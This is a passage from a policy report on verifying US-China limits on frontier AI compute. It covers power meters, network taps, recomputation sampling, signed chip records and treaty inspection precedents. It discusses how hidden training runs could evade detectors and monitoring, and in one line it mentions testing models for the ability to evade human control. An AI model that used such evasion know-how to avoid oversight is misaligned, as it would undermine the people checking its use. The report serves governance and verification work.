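Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with training they had arranged themselves. Kimpson found that a faulty detector can recognise obvious training and still miss disguised training, so an easy test is not enough. The experiment used one small model with 168 million parameters, but a real site would run many models, and someone would have to record all of them.

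### How much work a power meter can miss

A power meter might also show how much computation took place, because every operation uses energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Leaving aside the limit set by the chips' capacity, the most that an owner could hide is

hidden operations = (uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

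Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. One schedule they examined would hide at least 41%. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

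Suppose these percentages also hold for H100s, which have a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Over 100 days, the 100,000-chip site could perform at most 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Hidden work equal to 41% of that would be 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times California's threshold. Hidden work equal to 5.9% would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold but five times the EU's. A power meter is therefore much more useful combined with recomputation than alone.

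### Watching and limiting the network

Network taps can record what goes in and out of a data centre without revealing it to the verifier. They do this with hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that nobody can turn back into the data itself. The verifier receives the hashes straight away and can later ask for the data behind any of them. If the owner has changed even one letter of the data, the hash will not match.

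*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would fingerprint all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It would also rewrite parts of each message's technical header and adjust the timing of messages, since someone could hide information in either. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the owner could check that the device isn't leaking secrets. Neither side would have to trust a chip made by the other.

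The device is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training. To see the training, the verifier would also need taps on the links between the chips.

A simpler option is to make those links too slow for training. In ordinary training, groups of chips need to exchange updates to the model's weights every few seconds, whereas for inference they mainly need to receive prompts and send back answers. Suppose each rack of chips can send only 10 megabytes a second. That is enough for millions of words, but an update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte and would take about 28 hours to send.

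Bandwidth limits have the advantage of revealing nothing about the model, and technicians can enforce some of them by removing cables. The main doubt is about training methods that exchange updates less often, like the one used to train INTELLECT-1. Nobody has shown publicly how well these methods would work for a frontier model under such a tight limit.

Only observing the traffic is less reliable. Scher and Thiergart point out that both training and inference can split a model across the chips in a server, so the traffic inside the server may look similar in both cases. They also don't expect the number of chips on each job to be a useful sign in an international agreement, because a state that controls all the jobs can divide a large one into small ones.

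### Chips that sign records of their own work

A chip could also report what it ran. The trusted execution environments described earlier contain a secret key, which the chip can use to sign a statement that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer. The verifier then checks the signature instead of inspecting the model itself.

*Beyond Training* rates this as a near-term option for inference because the underlying hardware is already in commercial use. It estimates that companies could comply if a regulator required it within two or three years. However, it found that neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for running models offered the feature to customers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document one.

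*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that secure hardware for checking AI training still needs research and development. It considers the secure hardware on Nvidia's H100 better suited to checking work on a single chip than a training run across thousands of chips.

Signed records are also only as trustworthy as the chip that produces them. An American regulator might accept Nvidia's word that its chips keep accurate records, but a Chinese inspector probably wouldn't, and an American inspector would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded no single technique gives enough assurance against a capable state that plants a flaw during design or manufacture. Owners could not repair such a flaw with a software update. Signed records therefore look more useful for a government checking its own labs than for rival states checking each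 other.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Recomputation lets the verifier check a site's work without trusting the owner's chips. The owner divides the work into segments, keeps a log of each one, and gives the verifier a hash of every log entry soon after the work is done. Later, the verifier picks some segments at random. The owner feeds the data for those segments into a computer that the verifier trusts, which repeats the work and checks that the result is the same.

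A segment could be one conversation during inference, or the stretch between two saved versions of the model during training. *OVIG* (2026) lists what the owner has to save to make a training segment repeatable, including the starting weights, the order of the data, the random choices and the numerical settings. Most training methods also keep a running memory of earlier updates, which the owner has to save too. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar scheme for fine-tuning and inference, in which the verifier can check many segments at once because each one can be repeated separately.

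The verifier does not have to repeat much. If a fraction f of the segments are false and the verifier recomputes k of them, chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier recomputes 300 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 300, so checking a huge data centre takes about as much work as checking a medium-sized one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives a stricter example, in which 3,200 samples have a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsifies only 0.1% of the records.

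If the owner disguised a 10^26 FLOP run as ordinary work in the log, it would be much easier to catch. The run would use 29% of the site's capacity, so nine samples would give a 95% chance of finding part of it if the segments were of equal size. Falsifying 1% of the site's work over 100 days would hide only about 3% of such a run.

The calculation's main assumption is that the log covers all the work. If the owner ran secret training on chips that the log listed as idle, the verifier could recompute every conversation in the log and find nothing wrong. The verifier therefore also needs compute accounting, and Baker and colleagues want to use the power meters for this.

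The calculation also assumes that the owner cannot predict which segments the verifier will choose, and that a false segment always fails the check. If a false segment failed only half the time, the chance of catching the owner with 300 samples would drop from 95% to 78%.

### Why the repeated result may not match

An honest owner can also fail the check, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

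AI chips do billions of such sums, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. Small differences can eventually change a word, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and gave 80 different answers.

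One solution is to accept small differences and measure them. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the owner and the verifier agree in advance on the "seed" that determines the random choices. The verifier then runs its own copy of the model on the owner's text and checks whether the copy would have chosen the same token at each point. In testing, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the rest, the verifier could measure how far the owner's token was from the copy's choice.

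Karvonen and colleagues could detect within 300 tokens whether a provider had secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits each. A compressed model needs less hardware to run, which could free some of the chips for other work. The method requires no extra computation from the provider, and the verifier has less work than the provider because processing a finished answer is typically three to five times faster than generating one. But when the honest results came from different types of chip, they varied more, and the method had trouble detecting the subtlest change they tested.

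Any tolerance for honest differences in results gives a dishonest owner some room to hide things, so Cankaya, who works at MIRI, tried to remove the tolerance. Repeated runs gave results that were identical to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, weights, software and division of work between chips, and handled the same number of requests together. The exceptions came from one kind of operation, in which the order of the additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Few modern inference programs still use this operation.

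The owner therefore only has to record these conditions, most of which rarely change. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so the verifier might not need AI chips. In one test of part of a small model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those on the real chip.

This is slow, but sampling makes it affordable. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical exchanges a day with a model that has 100 billion active parameters would take about three processors. A pessimistic estimate, which assumes ten times as many samples and much longer texts, is 275 processors. Imitating the rounding would multiply both numbers by at least ten, but even 2,750 ordinary processors would cost little compared with 100,000 AI chips.

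Owners could instead use software that always adds in the same order. Cankaya cites one version that reduced the chips' output by about 20%, while the Chinese lab DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own. This approach may matter more for training, which Cankaya did not test. Training still commonly adds in an unpredictable order, although frontier developers already have reason to avoid this because repeatable runs are easier to debug.

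Even with exact matching, a mismatch would not prove that anyone had cheated, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory and the verifier's software can have bugs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations, ending in a clear finding of error or bad faith. Otherwise a cheat could explain away every discrepancy as a malfunction, or a few real malfunctions could destroy the agreement.

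### Keeping trade secrets

The trusted computer used for recomputation needs the model weights and customers' conversations. The owner will worry that a computer supplied by the verifier might copy this data, while the verifier will worry that one supplied by the owner might give false results.

The draft system overview would put the computer in a sealed room inside the owner's facility, with no connection to the outside. It could report only what the two sides had agreed on, such as whether a segment matched. Several computers from different makers would repeat the same check, so that a false result from any one of them would stand out.

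A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so 300 checks would reveal at most 300 bits. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters contains 8 trillion bits, which means the weights would be fairly safe. But a short description of a clever training method could still be valuable, so the owner would want to tightly control even these brief reports.

Power sensors can also leak secrets. Kimpson and colleagues note that other researchers have worked out a model's structure from a chip's magnetic field. A building-wide meter that takes two readings a second presumably reveals much less than a probe that takes 200,000 a second on one chip, which is a good reason to start with the meter.

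A data centre's owner could use techniques that prove the work was done correctly without showing it to anyone. Lawfare describes how such techniques could let the United States and China check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. The best-known is the zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Zero-knowledge proofs are still extremely slow for AI. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 30 minutes to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion parameters. At one step per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days. The verifier could ask for proofs of only a small random sample, so their slowness may not rule them out forever. The draft system overview lists zero-knowledge proofs as the second choice until they improve.

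### Prototypes

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilot projects that combine some of these methods. Amodo, a hardware firm, is using network taps together with the method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, is fitting checks to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and will publish both its failures and its successes. The article gives no results from either project.

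Independent attempts to break the methods are especially valuable here, because most experiments so far tested disguises that the researchers had devised themselves. The hidden training that Kimpson tested, for example, did not adapt to the detector, whereas a real cheat could buy the same chips and sensors and practise evading it in private.

Amodo stands to gain if governments buy this equipment, but others want it too. The firm reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier development.

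### Inference only, or training within limits?

Researchers disagree about what these checks should establish. Some would allow only inference at declared data centres, which would support a halt to frontier training. Others would let training continue and check that it stays within agreed limits.

Inference is much easier to check than training because the model does not change. Once the two sides have agreed on a list of approved models and recorded their hashes, the verifier needs only the prompts to repeat an answer, and a million tokens of text take up a few megabytes. Repeating a training step for a trillion-parameter model may require about 14 terabytes, including the optimizer's record of earlier updates. This difference also makes hidden training easier to stop, because a site that only serves customers has little need to save or send terabytes of new weights.

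*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes stricter measures for such sites. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, erasing a partly trained model before anyone can copy it elsewhere. Another is to recompute the outputs so precisely that almost nothing can be hidden in them. The author guesses that any one of the measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that getting around it would take at least a year. That estimate excludes rapid research by AI, which is now a large exception. Memory wiping also isn't ready, and Amodo lists it as still in development.

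Critics can fairly object that a halt would stop useful training as well as dangerous training. It also might not stop progress, since reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research both rely on inference. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VII*, a commentary on a draft treaty, said that in August 2025 AI models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer, but warned that monitoring would get harder as models improved. By October 2026, METR was attributing most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so inspectors would now also have to ask what the approved models were being used for.

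Checking that training stays within limits would let more work continue, including safety research, and this might persuade more states to sign. A limit on total compute would be the simplest to check. But according to the draft system overview, a verifier could learn little from the total about whether a lab is following more specific rules, such as training only models whose reasoning people can read. To check those rules, the verifier would have to confirm that the lab was using agreed code and data.

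The computing power needed for recomputation would not be the main obstacle. If a lab divided a run of 10^26 FLOP into 100,000 equal segments and the verifier repeated 300 of them, the verifier would redo 0.3% of the work, which would take about 87 H100s for 100 days. In practice, the verifier would need about 175 H100s just to hold the 14 terabytes in memory, and these could finish in about 50 days.

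A bigger obstacle is that training code and data are among a lab's most valuable secrets. The verifier would have to judge both whether the lab had used them and whether they complied with the rules. Labs change their methods constantly, so experts from two rival states would repeatedly have to decide whether a new technique was allowed. An inference-only rule avoids most of these arguments because it bans all large training.

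The technical case for starting with inference is therefore strong, but an agreement need not treat every site the same way. It could limit most data centres to inference and allow training only at a few, with human auditors, taps and recomputation all in place. Inspectors could then concentrate on the hardest checks at those sites, and any sign of training elsewhere would be suspicious.

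## Inspection between states that have signed an agreement

Power meters, network taps and recomputation are useful only once inspectors are allowed into the building. A government can require its own labs to admit them, but it has no such power over a rival government. The right of entry there has to come from an agreement, from which either side can withdraw.

### Why a rival state is harder to check than a lab

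An auditor who suspects a lab can ask people and companies that have no reason to protect it, such as the electricity company, the chip supplier or a former employee. If only the lab is lying, some of their answers will probably contradict its account. But a state can order all of them to give the same account, forge invoices to match, and imprison anyone who talks. Inspectors therefore need evidence that the state doesn't control, such as readings from their own instruments or another country's export records.

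The inspected state also has reason to fear that inspectors will spy on it. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi security services. The UN replaced the inspectorate before the end of the year. Chinese officials who remember this may well assume that some American inspectors work for the CIA, and American officials would have similar worries about Chinese inspectors. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, in which the openness that shows a state is complying may also make it less secure.

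Also, no court could force either side to comply. Nobody can fine China or the United States the way the European Commission can fine OpenAI, and both countries have a veto in the UN Security Council. The main penalty for breaking an agreement is that the other side stops keeping it. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The United States responded by withholding its own data, and the treaty expired three years later.

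Inspectors need to give early warning more than they need to prove guilt. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator any benefit. For AI, that time may be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A secret project might close a similar gap about as quickly, in which case inspectors who took a year to notice it would be too late.

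### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. During the 1980s the IAEA checked Iraq's declared nuclear material about twice a year, mostly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending billions of dollars on a secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit.

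The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. That June, one team photographed lorries driving away with equipment for enriching uranium while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

The inspectors' accounts of the declared material had been broadly right, but they did not cover the rest of the country. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare much more and lets inspectors visit undeclared buildings. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on the site. They can also swab surfaces and test the dust for nuclear material. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

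An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the earlier mistake, because the forbidden training run could take place in an undeclared building next door. Two visits a year would also be far too few, because a site with 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails in two ways. Inspectors can learn what a plant was making from particles of enriched uranium, which can stay on a wall for years, but a training run leaves no such particles, and the owner can wipe the servers. The IAEA also has little experience of inspecting the states that matter most for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons, and these countries choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection.

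*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, presents IAEA inspections there as a useful precedent. The IAEA works alongside two Chinese bodies, neither independent of the Communist Party, and the essay describes China's regulation of civil nuclear power as a success by most accounts. This is fair evidence that China can routinely accept foreign inspectors, but weaker evidence that it would let them into sites it would prefer to keep hidden.

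### Resident inspectors and yearly quotas

The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one, so the Americans watched the gate and could X-ray what came out.

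Resident inspectors would work well at the few factories that make advanced chips, where a team at the gate could count the finished products. But at a data centre, the forbidden product can leave through an optical fibre, so inspectors would also need to tap the network to detect it.

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year without having to accuse the other of anything. Together they carried out 328 before the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. On some visits, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened the front of it. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built.

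A sealed computer that reports only whether a piece of work matches its record would protect AI secrets in much the same way. But anyone can count covered warheads by eye, whereas an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The two sides would have to agree on the tools as well as the visits. Cold War negotiators faced a smaller version of this problem with radiation detectors, which the hosts could examine before the inspectors used them, but a neutron detector is much easier to examine than an AI chip.

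### Challenge inspections

In a challenge inspection, one state demands a visit to a particular place because it suspects a violation there. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Any of its 193 members can ask for an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state can't refuse, and only the convention's executive council can stop the visit, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

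The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let the team past the site's perimeter. Once the team is inside, the state can cover equipment and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, provided it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns another way.

Those deadlines add up to five days. A cluster of 580,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time, and deleting the evidence of an earlier run would take much less time. Moving the chips would be harder. The 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run would fill about 3,600 servers weighing roughly 130 kilograms each, or about 470 tonnes. Two dozen large lorries could carry that weight, but satellite images might show them, and the transformers and cooling plant would still be there when the inspectors arrived.

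Challenge inspections therefore look more useful for finding an undeclared data centre than for discovering what one has computed. A rule from the US-Soviet missile treaty of 1987 might improve them. Once inspectors named a site for a short-notice visit, the hosts had one hour to restrict the movement of missiles and nine hours to get the team there. An AI agreement could similarly forbid a data centre's owner to move servers or delete logs once the other side named the site. At an undeclared site, though, the inspectors would have to trust the owner not to delete logs before their arrival.

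No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of the site, looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and invites a demand for an inspection in return. Inspections under a yearly quota avoid most of these problems because they imply no accusation, so an AI agreement probably needs both kinds, with some of the quota open to undeclared buildings.

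The voting rule would not work in an agreement between only two states. If the United States wanted to inspect a Chinese site, a council of the two countries would tie one to one. The right to inspect would have to be automatic, perhaps with a limit on how often each side could use it.

### Interviews and whistleblowers under a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme from a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several of the laboratories in January 1991. Governments later spent six years negotiating an inspection system,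 but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

The Biological Weapons Convention is in some ways too pessimistic a precedent for AI, because a frontier training run needs a large building that uses a lot of power, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary vaccine plant. The convention is a closer precedent for research on algorithms, which a small team can do anywhere.

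Pasechnik's case shows how much one insider can reveal. If N people know about a secret training run and each has a chance p of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 500 people and a 0.5% chance each, this comes to 92%. With 50 people, it is 22%. A staff of 50 is more realistic for a secret project now that AI models write most of the leading labs' code.

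Even 0.5% may be much too high for a state that punishes disloyalty. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological programme for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. Assuming a staff of 30,000, that is one senior defector in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, the chance that someone would report a 500-person project within a year is about 0.1%. The comparison is crude because many Soviet staff knew only their own part of the work. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on whistleblowers alone.

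A treaty could encourage employees to report violations by requiring each party to exempt reports to the inspectorate from its secrecy laws and to offer asylum to the employees who make them and to their families. The reporting channel would have to be outside the control of the employee's government. The inspectorate would also need to check the reports, since a state could send false ones to waste inspectors' time or expose the channel.

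Fear of reprisal also limits formal interviews. In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to question people without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad for interviews. Few Iraqi scientists agreed to speak in private, and none went abroad for an interview. Inspectors of an AI project could reduce the danger to individuals by interviewing many employees, chosen at random, and asking them all the same questions, so that anyone who revealed something would be harder to identify. They could also compare the answers with the site's logs, which would make a rehearsed story harder to maintain.

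### Three proposals

The July 2025 report by Harack and colleagues is the most thorough general study of what states could verify. It finds that many international AI agreements look verifiable without speculative technology, but that some others, especially detailed rules for AI in weapons, face such severe technical and political obstacles that agreement is unlikely. The report also finds that research and policy work in the near future could make verification cheaper and less threatening to states' security.

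The optimism of the first finding depends a good deal on the type of agreement. The report rates several of them.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
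| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on frontier training belongs in the fourth row. The states would need to install purpose-built verification devices in their data centres and build another data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could examine secret evidence and release only the agreed result. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, algorithms improve fast, armies and spies use AI, and the treaty covers even those uses. They still think rules for data centres could be verifiable within a few years. Nobody appears to have started work on the scale they had in mind, so almost all of the five years' work remains.

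MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter in what it bans and more specific about who is in charge. Scher and colleagues would give control to an executive council with two members at first, the United States and China. Other powerful states could join the council later, and as many countries as possible would sign the agreement. The council would support each side's own efforts to check the other, not replace them. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, with help from challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

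Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. There would be fewer inspections as tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips improved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, that it would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they expect a race to superintelligence to be worse.

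Twelve researchers from China and the West published the newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November. It aims to turn broad goals for AI governance into specific claims that someone can check, and sets out three complementary approaches. Oversight-based verification corresponds roughly to the work of auditors and inspectors, proof-based verification to cryptography and recomputation, and infrastructure-based verification to checks on chips, power and networks.

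Each approach can catch what the others miss, as with the six layers in Baker and colleagues. Shih and colleagues add that the mechanisms are at different stages of development, and that officials and companies still have to help work out arrangements both countries would accept.

| Proposal | Who inspects | Access | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | States check each other, directly or through an institution | Devices in data centres and a shared, mutually checked data centre | Each state judges the other's compliance |
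| Scher and colleagues | The US, China and their partners, with intelligence agencies | Continuous physical access to chips at first | A council led by the US and China |
| Shih and colleagues | To be worked out with both countries' authorities | A mixture of oversight, proofs and infrastructure checks | To be worked out |

Handling disputes is the least developed part of inspection between states. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left an international body's powers, decision-making and response to violations as questions for future work, and they are still largely open. Under the New START nuclear treaty, a commission of American and Russian diplomats and technical experts met in private, normally twice a year, to discuss complaints. It had no power to punish anyone, but it let one side explain an odd reading before the other accused it in public. An AI commission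 would need to meet far more often and include engineers who could tell a software fault from a falsified record.

### An international agency or two-sided inspection

In an international agency like the IAEA, inspectors from many countries check every member. In two-sided inspection, as under the nuclear missile treaties, the rivals check each other. The draft treaty leans towards two-sided inspection, although it is open to other states.

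Every country can use an international agency's findings. If American inspectors clear a Chinese data centre instead, India or France has to take the Americans' word for it, and might suspect the two powers of making a private deal. An agency can also raise a suspicion without turning it into a quarrel between two governments, and it can serve countries that can't afford their own inspectors.

But an agency would risk exposing a lab's methods to dozens of governments instead of one, since an inspector from a third country might work for that country's intelligence service. The shortage of experts would also be worse, since the agency would compete with the labs for staff and probably have to recruit from many member states.

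The strongest argument for inspection between two states is that it can start quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their missile treaty in December 1987, and inspections started the following July. After more than a decade of negotiations, the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and it came into force more than four years later. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be about 46 times as large in four years.

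Rivals also have the strongest reason to inspect each other carefully. An international civil servant might accept a weak explanation to keep the peace, while an American inspector in China, or a Chinese inspector in America, would have good reason to report even a small discrepancy. But such a system depends on relations between the two governments, as the end of inspections under New START showed.

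Argentina and Brazil combine bilateral and international inspection. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones, and the IAEA inspects both countries as well. They were on much better terms than the United States and China are, and neither had nuclear weapons. Even so, the same order would suit AI. The countries that own most of the chips would start by inspecting each other, and a small international staff would have access to the results so that other states could eventually rely on them.

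### Where US-China diplomacy stands

Governments are still a long way from any of this. In November 2024 the United States and China made an agreement about AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on it with talks about military AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* listed a broader AI dialogue among the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but warned that disputes over intent, access, verification and security could easily derail it.

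*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations. Later that month, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

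The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says "AI" throughout. This difference is harmless in an announcement, but the two versions of a treaty would need to mean exactly the same thing.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, set out fairly concrete expectations for the November round: a shared scale for grading risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, consequences for failing to report, and a voice for more countries. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).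 A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session of the AI dialogue that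 month. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel relies on governments to report on themselves, so it has the same weaknesses as self-reporting by labs. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would add joint consultation and review after an incident, involving technical officials and industry representatives. This would at least give the other government a chance to ask questions.

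Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to have taken a public position on verification. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation and wouldn't allow it, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance but is willing to keep talking to Washington. This suggests that Beijing might prefer an international agency, while the current US administration would be more likely to accept a bilateral arrangement, if it accepted inspection at all.

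Scholars in China have gone further than their government. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues for tests that third parties can repeat and records that reveal tampering. In a 2026 opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. An agreed list of such duties would at least give verifiers some claims to check.

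### Should the two countries try?

Sceptics can make a strong argument from the size of the prize. Suppose a state would gain G by cheating successfully and lose L if the other side caught it, and p is the chance of getting caught. Cheating pays, on average, whenever

p < G ÷ (G + L)

If a state would gain nine times as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need a better than 90% chance of catching it to deter it. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance may think the gain is a hundred times the loss, and then even a 99% chance is not quite enough. No existing method comes close to that detection rate against a determined state.

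An agreement might also constrain the United States more than China. Lawsuits, journalists or employees could expose a secret violation by an American lab. *Local detours on a narrow path* warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce their own country's laws consistently, let alone a treaty. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, a treaty with weak verification is worse than none, because a side that cheats catches up with the one that slows down to comply.

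Supporters reply that the agreement doesn't require trust. The US and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles while still aiming thousands of warheads at each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce. Each country has a reason to hold back if it is confident enough that the other is doing the same.

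A state may also gain less from cheating than the sceptics fear, because it would endanger itself if it secretly trained a model it couldn't control. Only governments that take loss of control seriously will find this persuasive. Leaders who were confident in their own engineers would still think cheating was worthwhile.

States also have less demanding options than signing a treaty now. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of emerging threats and of ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It notes that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July for similar preparation. This preparation commits neither side to a limit, so the sceptics' argument about a weak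 treaty doesn't apply to it.

Preparing together has a good precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not approve it for sixteen years, largely because of doubts about how accurately anyone could measure the explosions. In August and September 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a blast. The two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

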